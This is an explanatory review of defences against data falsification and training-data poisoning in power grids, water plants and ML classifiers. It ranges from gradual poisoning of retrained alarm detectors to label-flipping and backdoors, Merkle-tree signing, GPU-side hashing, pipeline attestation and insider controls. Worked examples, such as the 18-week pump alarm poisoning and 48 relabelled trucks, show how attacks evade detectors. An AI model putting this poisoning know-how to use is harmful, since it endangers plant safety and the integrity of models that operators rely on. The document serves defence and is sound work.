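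The attackers are also assumed to have extensive access. Even PCGAN's weakest attacker controls the conventional meters and the more advanced units at nine sites, and the attacker in the noise tests replaces every reading. Authentication codes would stop both attackers if they controlled only the network.

At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a control centre that estimated the state every five minutes would also get about 14 false alarms a day.

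### Protecting selected meters

Operators can prevent undetectable attacks by protecting meters. With $n$ unknown angles, they have to protect at least $n$ meters to rule out every attack of the form $a=Hc$, because protecting fewer would let an attacker control more than $m-n$ meters, which is enough to construct such an attack. For the 300-bus grid, that means protecting at least 299 of the 1,122 meters. The protected meters must also be chosen so that their readings alone determine every angle.

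An operator can also protect only the most important buses. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*, treat this as a problem of connecting points in a network. A protected flow meter fixes the difference between the angles at the two ends of its line. The reference bus has an angle of zero by definition, so a chain of protected meters from it to another bus fixes that bus's angle. The operator looks for the cheapest set of chains that reaches all the chosen buses.

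A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the voltage angle directly using a GPS clock, so it can replace part of a chain. In one of their examples, protecting a PMU at bus 5 and a flow meter on the line from bus 5 to bus 7 is enough to defend bus 7.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) says that protecting only the minimum set may reduce redundancy and occasionally leaves gaps in security. PMUs are expensive to install across a whole grid. Their GPS timestamps alone do not protect the measured values, so the survey is too optimistic in saying that the timestamps prevent attackers from compromising the measurements.

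### Changing the lines

Moving-target defence changes the grid so that the attacker's copy of $H$ goes out of date. Some transmission lines have devices that can adjust the line's reactance, which limits how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Operators normally use these devices to steer power between lines.

Suppose the operator halves the reactance of the first line to the town. That line now carries 2 MW per unit of angle, so $H$ changes from $(1,1,2)$ to $(2,1,3)$. An attacker who still adds $(5,5,10)$ shifts the estimate by 3.21 and changes the residual by $(-1.43,1.79,0.36)$, a vector of length 2.31. The test would detect this attack about half the time, whereas it could not detect it before the change.

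The adjustment also moves real power. If the station sends out 100 MW, the first line now carries 67 MW instead of 50, above its limit of 55. The operator would have to reduce the station's output and buy power elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, compared seven ways of choosing the adjustments on a simulated 118-bus grid. About a fifth of the lines had devices, each of which could change its line's reactance by up to half. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the results were:

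| Method of choosing adjustments | Attacks detected | Added cost per hour | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit optimisation | 95.7% | $5,300 | 19.5 s |
| Robust optimisation | 93.8% | $8,900 | 16.7 s |
| Data-driven optimisation | 93.2% | $15,700 | 8.4 s |
| Optimisation with a neural cost model | 94.4% | $12,900 | 0.78 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.3% | $7,600 | 0.12 s |
| Variational autoencoder | 78.1% | $10,200 | 0.25 s |
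| Xiao and Weng's diffusion model | 98.5% | $1,700 | 0.59 s |

The diffusion model, a type of generative model, was trained on 100 cost-benefit solutions for each of 700 operating conditions, with extra weight on the best ones. In the comparison, the older method seems to have been run only once per condition. Running it 100 times and keeping the best plan would take about 33 minutes, which might narrow the gap and would still allow a new plan every hour. Earlier analysis suggests that hourly changes may be frequent enough, because attackers need time to learn the new $H$.

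Even at $1,700 an hour, a year of continuous use would cost about $15 million. The detection rates may also overstate how often subtle attacks would be caught, because the simulated attacks moved every voltage and angle by at least a tenth of its normal range. A smaller shift leaves a smaller residual. In the two-line example, even the largest permitted adjustment catches a 5 MW shift only half the time.

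An attacker who keeps watching can learn the new settings too, especially if the operator uses the same plan whenever demand is similar. Xiao and Weng's model therefore produces five plans for each condition, and the operator can choose among them at random. The extra plans also help when some devices are in use steering power. With about 20 per cent of devices unavailable, at least one of the five plans was still usable about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 25 per cent for the single plan from cost-benefit optimisation.

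## Training on data falsified in transit

When an attacker stops altering readings, a model that has finished training works as before. A model that keeps learning from incoming readings may not recover as quickly, because the false readings have already changed it. The attacker can do this without access to stored data, because the historian records the false readings along with the genuine ones.

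### An alarm limit that follows the pump

Engineers retrain attack detectors because industrial plants change. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite tests on a small water-treatment plant where a detector trained on one recording was useless on a later one because the plant had drifted so much. A simple safeguard is to retrain only on readings that raised no alarm, which keeps sudden falsifications out of the training data but not gradual ones.

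Suppose a pump's motor draws 20 kW, and this slowly rises as the bearings wear. The detector raises an alarm when the power is more than 2 kW above a learned average, so the limit starts at 22 kW. Each week, it calculates a new average from three quarters of the old average and one quarter of that week's mean reading. An attacker on the link to the historian wants it to accept 29 kW, a dangerous overload. Reporting 29 kW immediately would raise an alarm, and the detector would discard the reading. The attacker therefore reports 1.6 kW more than the current average each week:

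| Week | Reported power | New average | New alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 kW | 20.4 kW | 22.4 kW |
| 2 | 22.0 kW | 20.8 kW | 22.8 kW |
| 3 | 22.4 kW | 21.2 kW | 23.2 kW |
| 10 | 25.2 kW | 24.0 kW | 26.0 kW |
| 18 | 28.4 kW | 27.2 kW | 29.2 kW |

The motor really draws 20 kW throughout, and the alarm never goes off. After 18 weeks the attacker can leave the network, and a real overload of 29 kW will raise no alarm.

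The damage fades if the detector keeps training on true readings. The limit falls to 27.4 kW after one week and 25.0 kW after three. A detector that gave each new week a weight of only 5 per cent would take 88 weeks to poison instead of 18, but its limit would still be 28.0 kW three weeks after the attack. If the engineers stopped retraining, the limit would stay at the level the attacker set.

This alarm has only an upper limit. If it also flagged readings more than 2 kW below the average, the true 20 kW would set it off as soon as the falsification ended. To stay hidden, an attacker would then have to make the detector accept both the planned attack and normal readings, which is harder.

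### Two early studies with different results

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reported the first tests of this attack on neural-network detectors. The tests used recordings from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The recordings contain 51 sensor and actuator values a second, from seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. The detector was a small autoencoder. The attacker controlled one sensor and had full knowledge of the detector, but had to send the same false readings to the detector and the controller.

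For each of ten attacks, the researchers searched for a series of false signals that would raise no alarm and together make the retrained detector accept the attack. The retrained detector also had to accept normal data. One search method moved the signal towards the attack in the largest steps possible without raising an alarm. The other calculated how each change in the false signal would affect the retrained model.

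None of the ten attacks succeeded against the detector at full size, but four succeeded at between a third and 70 per cent of full size. The detector had missed one of these four reduced attacks even before any poisoning, so that attack's success is little evidence that the poisoning worked. Halving the alarm threshold stopped it. Adding two related signals, such as the states of a valve and a pump, stopped the other three, even when the researchers reduced them further.

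In tests on artificial signals, the number of false samples the attacker needed rose almost in proportion to the number of genuine samples in the training set. The largest attacks that worked required more false samples than genuine ones.

Kravchik and colleagues then retested seven of the SWaT attacks, and this time the poisoning usually worked. Against a detector that examined two time steps at once, all seven succeeded with between 1 and 11 false samples, each lasting at least one full cycle of the signal. Against a detector that examined 30 time steps, six succeeded but needed between 5 and 39 samples. The seventh, a slow, steady fall in a tank's reported level, failed.

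The two studies conflict on two attacks that falsify the level of the plant's first tank. Both detectors used the same four signals, two time steps and the same threshold. In the first study, even an attack a quarter as large as the sensor's normal range failed, whereas in the second, attacks as large as the whole range succeeded after one or two false samples. The reason is unclear, but the studies differed in at least two ways. The first stopped training its detector once the reconstruction error was below 0.01, while the second continued until the error fell to 0.001. The second also simulated the attacks by altering clean recordings, because the researchers did not have the true water levels during the recorded attacks. The first paper's conclusion that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated" therefore seems too general.

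The later study also tested three defences, including a lower threshold and longer sequences. Lowering the threshold made poisoning slower or impossible, and on the SWaT data the threshold could fall to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms. Longer sequences also slowed poisoning but made ordinary detection slightly worse, with the F1 score falling from 0.846 for single time steps to 0.828 for sequences of 30.

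The third defence ran two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and raised an alarm if either one did. On artificial signals, a large attack required 8 false samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against the pair. Those 62 samples contained about six times as much data as the original training set. An attacker would have to keep falsifying data for a long time, during which an operator might notice or the plant might change.

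### Attack data in an offline training set

Many plants retrain only occasionally, on records exported from the historian. If an attack went unnoticed, the export includes the falsified readings, labelled "normal".

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such contamination on 11 detectors, again with SWaT data. They trained each detector on normal readings from 44 sensors and actuators, then repeated the training with contaminated data. In one test, they added randomly chosen attack readings to the normal ones, and in another, the attack readings closest to the average normal reading. In a third, they added noise to some of the normal readings. The contamination amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training set.

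Random attack readings did the most damage overall. The table gives each detector's F1 score with clean training data and its lowest score under any contamination:

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated a reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
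| Angle-based detector | Angles between a reading and its neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | Error in reconstruction from the main linear patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
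| Histogram detector | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from large clusters of readings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from the centre of the most typical readings | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The detectors that scored best on clean data were among those most affected by contamination. With 1 per cent contamination, the scores of the LSTM autoencoder and the three detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours all fell to 0.44 or below. At one reading a second, this level of contamination is about 46 minutes of attack data in just over three days of normal data. At their worst, the three neighbour-based detectors scored no better than a detector that flags every reading, which would score about 0.22 on this data.

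These detectors are weak because a few attack readings in the training set give later readings from the same attack close neighbours, which makes them look normal. Principal component analysis and the histogram detector summarise the whole training set, so a few false readings change them little. The isolation forest performed no worse after training on contaminated data, but it missed 42 per cent of attacked readings even when trained on clean data.

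The experiment may exaggerate the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings randomly into training and test sets for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so a contaminated training set could contain readings taken seconds before or after the test readings. This is a fair test of an attacker who repeats an old attack, but a new attack would probably have fewer close neighbours in the training data.

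The experiment was also too favourable to the detectors, because the researchers set every alarm threshold using clean, correctly labelled data that included attacks. Few plants would have such data.

Added noise had little effect, but its standard deviation was only 15 per cent of each sensor's normal standard deviation. The noise was also random, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a steady bias like the one in the pump example.

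### Machines that exchange model updates

Several waterworks can train a shared model without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records, sends the model's parameters to its neighbours and averages the ones it receives with its own. An attacker who falsifies these messages changes the model directly, without falsifying any readings. The damage can spread, because each affected site sends its corrupted average to its neighbours in the next round.

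An attacker who captures one of the machines can make it send false parameters to all its neighbours, and the other machines can no longer rely on anything it has learned. When the attacker alters only the parameters sent over one link, the machines at both ends still follow the training procedure, and the sender's genuine parameters still reach its other neighbours. Blocking that sender doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can switch to another link in the next round.

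Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, recommend signed updates and replay protection, which should stop most attacks on links. As with captured sensors, these measures do not stop a malicious machine with valid credentials, so machines need another defence for that case and for links without authentication.

Fang, Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *RESIST*, propose a defence for networks with no central server. They assume that the attacker can alter at most $b$ incoming links at any machine in any round. The attacker can choose different links each round and send any false values over them. A captured machine is a special case in which the attacker permanently alters all of its outgoing links.

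RESIST replaces the ordinary average with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, a machine discards the $b$ highest and $b$ lowest values from its neighbours, then averages the rest with its own. Suppose $b$ is 1, the machine's own value is 0.50, and it receives these five updates, the last of them false:

> 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 9.00

The ordinary mean of the five is 2.20. The trimmed mean discards 0.48 and 9.00, and the machine averages the other three with its own value:

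$$\frac{0.50+0.51+0.53+0.50}{4}=0.51$$

If the attacker sends −9.00 instead, the machine discards −9.00 and 0.53, and the result is 0.4975. Any other false value gives a result between these two. The attacker can still influence the result, but only within the range of the honest values. If the attacker altered two links while $b$ was set to 1, one extreme value would survive the trimming and could move the average by any amount.

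After one or more rounds of exchange and trimming, each machine adjusts its parameters using its own data. The attacker on the links cannot interfere with this step. Each machine discards $2b$ updates per parameter, so the network needs many links. At least two machines must still have a route to all the others after every machine has lost any $2b$ of its incoming links.

### What the proof covers and what the tests covered

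Fang and colleagues prove that when a model's training error has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it, the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each learning step until it reaches a floor. The floor is higher when the machines' data differ more, and it disappears when every machine has the same training objective. For neural networks, they prove only that training approaches a point where small changes to the parameters bring little improvement.

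They also show how much the machines gain by working together. If all the records come from the same source and each of the $M$ machines has $N$ of them, the statistical part of the error scales at best as $1/\sqrt{MN}$, as if the machines pooled their data, and at worst as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as if each learned alone. With 50 machines, this part of the error would be about seven times smaller in the best case than in the worst. Where it falls in this range depends on the attack and the trimming.

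For 50 machines and one altered link per machine, the formula in the proof requires more than $10^{100}$ exchanges between learning steps, while the experiments used between 1 and 50. Fang and colleagues call the requirement conservative, but the guarantee does not cover any practical setting of this size, so the evidence for RESIST comes from the experiments.

The experiments used two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), usually with 50 machines. On MNIST, ordinary decentralised training reached 88.2 per cent accuracy without an attack, but its accuracy collapsed when the attacker altered a single link. With four altered links, RESIST's accuracy fell by about 0.7 percentage points from its level without an attack, or by about 3 points when each machine had examples of only one digit. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reached 59.2 per cent,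 RESIST's accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

The attacks were much milder than the theory allows. The attacker altered four links in a network of roughly 600 connected pairs of machines, whereas the theory allows four at every machine, or 200 in all. In the MNIST tests, the attacker also altered the same links throughout each run and sent random values, which are probably less harmful than carefully chosen ones. The results show that trimming prevents the collapse that one bad link can cause, but not how well RESIST would work against an attacker who used the full allowance.

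Larger networks also seem to need more exchanges. With 100 machines, training on MNIST became unstable with ten exchanges per learning step but stayed stable with 20.

### Protecting retraining when the plant really changes

A plant can also defend itself by changing how it retrains. The table shows four such measures applied to the pump, and robust averaging, such as the trimmed mean, applied to the shared model. The figures are calculated from the example, not measured in experiments. They are based on the assumption that genuine wear can raise the motor's power by 0.3 kW a week, a rise that the unprotected detector would follow without an alarm.

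| Measure | Effect on the attack | Cost when the change is real |
|---|---|---|
| Hold new data back for four weeks | Poisoning takes about 38 weeks instead of 18 | Wear sets off the alarm from week 8 |
| Test each new model on fixed, trusted data that includes a 25 kW fault | The test blocks the update in week 8 | The test also blocks a correct model for a new pump that normally draws 25 kW |
| Let the average move by at most 0.1 kW per retraining | Poisoning takes 70 weeks | Wear sets off the alarm from week 10 |
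| Roll back to an earlier model | Removes the poison if the model is older than the attack | The detector loses what it has learned about genuine wear since then |
| Average the sites' updates robustly | A false update can move the result only within the range of the honest ones | The average may ignore the only site with a new pump |

The false alarms in the table would not stop by themselves. If the detector trains only on readings that raised no alarm, it stops learning about the wear once the alarm goes off. An engineer then has to approve the flagged readings and, after enough false alarms, may approve them routinely, which would also let an attacker's readings through.

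Holding data back for four weeks gives engineers time to find falsified readings and delete them before the detector trains on them, so they don't have to change the model. If they find the falsification later, the delay has only slowed the attacker.

A trusted test set has to contain attacks or faults as well as normal readings. In both of Kravchik's studies, poisoning counted as successful only if the detector raised no alarm on clean, normal data, so a test on normal data alone would have passed every successfully poisoned detector. Labelled attacks would have revealed the damage to the neighbour-based detectors in the contamination study, whose F1 scores fell from above 0.8 to about 0.2. But a test set can't reveal that a detector has learned to accept an attack the set doesn't contain. After a major change to the plant, engineers also have to build a new test set from recent data, which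 may itself be false.

Rollback works only if the engineers know roughly when the falsification began. In week 18, going back one week lowers the pump's limit only from 29.2 to 28.8 kW. Dang and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of a model and logs of its updates, which would help engineers find the last sound version. The engineers would also have to remove the false readings from the historian, or the detector could learn the same error again at the next retraining.

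Robust averaging can discard honest updates from sites that differ from the rest. If one of five waterworks installs a new pump and its correct parameter is 0.90 while the others are near 0.50, the trimmed mean discards the 0.90 just as it discarded the false 9.00. Dang and colleagues warn that large differences between sites can make honest minority updates look suspicious, and that methods that hide individual updates for privacy can also hide signs of an attack. A site with unusual equipment could keep part of its model local so that averaging doesn't erase what it has learned.

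Pump wear and an attacker altering the readings can produce the same slow rise in reported power. A technician can tell them apart by measuring the power at the motor with a portable meter. If the meter shows 20 kW while the historian records 24 kW, the engineers can discard the held-back readings before the detector trains on them. If both show 24 kW, they can approve the data and repair the pump.

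## Unauthorised changes to a stored training set

Poisoning the pump's alarm limit through the sensor link took 18 weeks. An attacker who can write to the stored training set can relabel old records in minutes. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests how few labels such an attacker would have to change to make a traffic classifier fail on trucks, and proposes a way to detect the change before training starts.

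### Trucks labelled as cars

The classifier identifies vehicles by sound. Its data set contains about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles, made by microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4 per cent of the recordings and trams 6.3 per cent, while trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles each make up between 2 and 3 per cent. A program converts each recording into a spectrogram, an image that shows how loud each pitch is over time, and a small neural network learns to sort the spectrograms into the six classes. If the network mistakes trucks for cars, heavy vehicles could go unnoticed on a road with a weight limit.

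The attacker can edit the files that list the recordings and their labels, perhaps as a dishonest employee or by breaking into a company that does the labelling. Dahme picked truck recordings at random, changed their labels to "car", left the sound untouched, and trained the network three times at each level of poisoning:

| Labels changed | Share of all recordings | Trucks classified as cars | Overall accuracy |
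|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | About 0% | 87.6% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 95.7% | 87.6% |
| 96 | 1% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
| 192 | 2% | 95.7% | 86.4% |

Overall accuracy is the share of all test recordings that the network classifies correctly. About 27 of every 1,000 recordings are trucks, so a network that got every truck wrong would lose at most 2.7 percentage points. For any model, if the test data has the same mix of classes as the training data, misclassifying the targeted class can't lower overall accuracy by more than that class's share of the data. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of this classifier even without an attack, since a program that always answered "car" would score about 84 per cent.

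Results for each class would reveal the failure at once, but an attacker who can edit the training labels can often edit the test labels too. If the trucks in the test set are also labelled "car", the poisoned network appears to classify them correctly.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. If the clean network had recognised the trucks, misclassifying 95.7 per cent of them would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy did not fall at all with 48 changed labels. Perhaps the clean network already got most trucks wrong, for example by mistaking them for buses, but Dahme doesn't report how many it recognised. The training set also contained only about 182 trucks, fewer than the 192 in the last row of the table.

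The main result is still plausible, because the 48 changed labels, although described as "0.5 per cent", belong to 26 per cent of the truck recordings in the training set. An attack on a class with thousands of examples would probably need far more changes.

Dahme also tried a backdoor, in which the attacker marks the altered examples so that the model fails only when the mark is present. The mark was a small white square in the corner of the spectrogram. The network classified 94.87 per cent of trucks as cars with or without the mark, so relabelling alone was enough to cause the errors. An attacker who targets a rare class may therefore need access only to the labels.

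### One hash for the whole dataset

The proposed defence begins by hashing each recording together with its label:

$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i\,\|\,y_i\,\|\,h_i^{\text{wav}}\,\|\,h_i^{\text{feat}})$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the bars join the items end to end. The items are the recording's identifier, its label $y_i$, and hashes of the sound file and the spectrogram. The label has to be included because it is the only item this attack changes.

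A Merkle tree then combines these hashes into one. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, called the root, remains. Suppose there are eight recordings, and someone changes the label of recording 6 from "truck" to "car". In the table, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together, and the other names follow the same pattern:

| Level | Hashes | What changes |
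|---|---|---|
| Recordings | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 | H6 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 | H56 |
| Fours | H1234, H5678 | H5678 |
| Root | H12345678 | H12345678 |

Four of the 15 hashes change, including the root. An engineer who still has the original tree can find the altered label by following the differences down from the root to H5678, H56 and H6.

The tree also lets an auditor check a single recording without the rest of the dataset. To check recording 6, the auditor needs only three extra hashes, H5, H78 and H1234. The auditor hashes the recording with its label to get H6, combines that with H5 to get H56, adds H78 to get H5678, adds H1234 to get the root, and compares the result with the signed root. Checking one recording out of eight takes three extra hashes because $2^3=8$, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. A dataset of a million samples requires 20, since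 $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, which comes to 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Correcting one label in a set of a million samples takes equally little computation, because the program only has to recalculate the hashes between that sample and the root. Before training, though, it has to hash every sample, since any of them could have changed.

Whoever prepares the dataset signs the root and publishes it in an append-only log. Dahme suggests using the version-control system Git, a public log like those for website certificates, or a blockchain. Git is probably the weakest choice, because an administrator can rewrite its history unless other people have copies. Before every run, the training program rebuilds the tree, checks the signature and compares the new root with the published one. If the roots differ, the program stops before loading any data.

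The signature uses ML-DSA-65, a NIST standard designed to resist quantum computers. A plant may need to show years later what data a model was trained on, and by then an attacker with a quantum computer could forge older types of signature. The log also gives some protection against such forgery, because a forged record dated 2026 would have no log entry from that year.

### Checking data as it reaches the processor

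A check before training can't detect changes made to the files after the check and before the processor reads them. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) closes most of this gap by hashing each batch of data once it is in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that trains the model. The check covers changes made on the network, at the site that hosts the dataset or on the user's own disk.

A Merkle tree is awkward here because training programs shuffle the samples and may mix data from several suppliers. For datasets, Sentry therefore uses a lattice hash, which adds the samples' hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If three samples had the hashes 7, 5 and 9 and the fixed number were 16, the sum of 21 would become 5, whatever the order of the samples. Real hashes each consist of many such numbers. Sentry keeps a running total for each supplier and compares it with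 the total that the supplier signed.

Gan and Ghodsi tested the check on 50,000 small photographs and 40,000 pieces of text. With batches of 32 samples, it took 13 per cent of the time spent loading and preparing the photographs, and 5 per cent for the text. In a comparison system that did this work on an ordinary processor, it took 41 per cent for the photographs and 76 per cent for the text. The slowdown of a whole training run would be smaller, since these figures exclude the training itself. Storing a hash for every sample made the photograph dataset 6.5 per cent larger and the text dataset 5 per cent larger.

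Sentry can detect an altered sample only after the whole dataset has passed through the GPU. By then, the sample has already influenced the model, and the engineers have to discard the model. Sentry also seems to hash only the content of each sample, not its label. In the photograph tests, the hashed block was exactly the size of one image, which leaves no room for a label. If so, Sentry would not detect the 48 relabelled trucks. Adding the label to the hash would fix this with almost no overhead.

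### Recording every stage

Neither a signed root nor Sentry shows how a dataset was made. If someone has tampered with the program that makes the spectrograms, a signature added afterwards certifies the false images. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) therefore records each stage of the pipeline. Its software hashes all of a stage's inputs and outputs and signs a record of them, together with details of the program that ran. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace a finished model back to the original recordings. An append-only log, built as a Merkle tree, stores the records and the expected hashes of approved data and programs.

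Each stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's administrator shouldn't be able to alter. The hardware can prove which program is running there, and it generates the key that signs the record. If someone altered the spectrogram program, its hash would not match the approved hash, so the next stage would reject its output.

In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues have yet to run fuller benchmarks, and their design did not fully cover GPUs. They also assume that the hardware works correctly and that the log's operator is honest. Atlas is probably excessive for a plant that trains one small detector on its own computer. It would be more useful where an outside company trains the model in the cloud, because the plant's engineers can't inspect that company's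 machines.

Other researchers have worked on proving that individual steps of the pipeline were carried out correctly. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) reviewed this work in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* and found no system that covered the whole pipeline. They singled out data preparation as a stage that nobody could yet fully verify.

### Proving what a model learned from

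A supplier could show a customer a correctly signed dataset and then train the model on different data. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer has to keep a signed record of every update to the model. Each entry contains fingerprints of the model before and after the update, and of the data used for it. The model's fingerprint after one update has to match its fingerprint before the next, so the trainer can't insert an undeclared update between them. A checking program also repeats a random sample of updates (1 per cent in the main tests) to confirm that the declared data produces the declared result.

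If each update has a 1 per cent chance of being rerun as a check, a single false update will usually go undetected. The chance that all the false updates go undetected falls to 37 per cent if there are 100 of them and 5 per cent if there are 300. Poisoning usually affects many updates, because training goes through the data repeatedly.

Hashing billions of parameters after every update would be slow, so the fingerprint instead uses a fixed set of random combinations of the parameters. To change the model without changing any of these combinations, an attacker has to alter many parameters at once, which is easier to detect. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint revealed every change that meaningfully affected the model's output.

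Keeping the record increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent for a language model with two billion parameters. Earlier cryptographic proofs took up to a second per update for a model 200 times smaller. A statistical method from 2023 required less computation but often failed to detect when a trainer had added undeclared data.

The record can also show that a model did not learn from a particular sample. After an attack, a supplier could use it to prove that a replacement model was not trained on the falsified records.

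However, these speeds depend on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy or alter it, which is a strong assumption because the trainer controls the machine. A slower version would replace the disguised code with cryptographic proofs.

### Changes that pass the checks

The table compares the three ways of protecting a dataset, using the traffic classifier as the example:

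| What the attacker changes | Signed Merkle tree | Sentry | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label, before anyone signs the data | Missed | Missed | Missed, but the records show which stage it came from |
| A stored recording, after signing | Caught before training | Caught after one pass through the data | Caught before the next stage |
| A stored label, after signing | Caught before training | Apparently missed | Caught before the next stage |
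| The program that makes the spectrograms | Missed if signing comes later | Missed if signing comes later | Caught |
| Data in the GPU's memory, after the check | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the protected environment covers the GPU |

The most basic limit is that a signature can't reveal data that was already false when someone signed it, such as readings falsified in transit. Dahme counts a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but builds the tree after the labelling, so the tree would protect that company's false labels. In the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), security agencies from eight countries warn that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before a dataset was published. The centre recommends keeping outside data on an isolated system until someone has tested it.

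For the traffic classifier, one such test would be to listen to a random sample of the "car" recordings. With 48 mislabelled trucks among about 8,150 recordings, a sample of 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one truck, and a sample of 500 would have a 95 per cent chance. A single truck could be an honest mistake, so finding one would be a reason to check more recordings.

A stolen signing key lets an attacker change labels, rebuild the tree and sign the new root. Compromised signing software, which Balan and colleagues warn of in photo editors, poses the same problem as a compromised hospital scanner. An append-only log helps in both cases if somebody reads it and questions unexpected entries, because the attacker has to add an entry for the new root and can't remove the old one.

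An authorised insider can change the training set without stealing anything. The change has a valid signature and a proper log entry, which investigators can use to identify the person responsible, but only once someone becomes suspicious. As an example of an insider attack, Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged AI models at ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Tampering with data after it has been checked is harder for an attacker but also harder to detect. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious add-on to the training software can alter data in memory after the files have passed every check. A plant therefore has to control which software runs on the training machine as carefully as it controls the data.

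### Access, approval and recovery

Much of the remaining risk comes from people with legitimate access, and official guidance covers this risk too. On 22 May 2025, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced NSA's joint guidance on AI data security. The guidance comes from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, and its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure. NSA recommends access controls and protection against insiders from the moment data arrives, in addition to the signatures and the append-only record of changes. It also recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed, instead of overwriting the old one.

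For the traffic classifier, the people who label recordings could be allowed to propose labels but not to change approved ones. The training program needs only read access to the data. Nobody who can edit the dataset should be able to sign it alone.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) go further and recommend that more than one person authorise any change to a dataset. Their advice is for developers of the most advanced AI models, but it would also suit a plant. It works best if the training program accepts only a root that two people have signed. Otherwise, an administrator could bypass this rule by editing the database directly and signing the result alone.

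The second person also needs enough information to judge the change. A request to correct 48 of 9,600 labels looks routine unless it also shows that the number of trucks would fall from 182 to 134. An attacker could hide that fall by relabelling 48 cars as trucks, so the approver should also check how many labels move from each class to each other class, and listen to some of the recordings.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures slow work down. A plant that retrains its model every week can't ask two people to approve every new reading. It could require two approvals only for changes to old records and labels, which should be rare, and hold new readings back for a few weeks, as in the pump example.

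A version history makes recovery easier. Spoczynski and colleagues describe LakeFS, a system that tracks changes to stored data and lets a training program refer to a particular version. If a root fails its check, the engineers can compare the current tree with the last signed one, find the altered labels and restore them. They can use the training records to find and retrain every model that learned from the altered version. If an insider signed the change, no root will fail its check, so the engineers have to work backwards through the versions to find the last sound one.

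Recovery also depends on a copy that the attacker could not reach. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in separate places, using write-once storage, and rehashing the copies at regular intervals. A backup that automatically mirrors the main database is not enough, because it copies the false labels too.

If a plant retrains once a year and checks the root only before training, a changed label could go unnoticed for almost 12 months. If the plant also deletes backups after 30 days, it could delete the last correct copy long before anyone looks for it.
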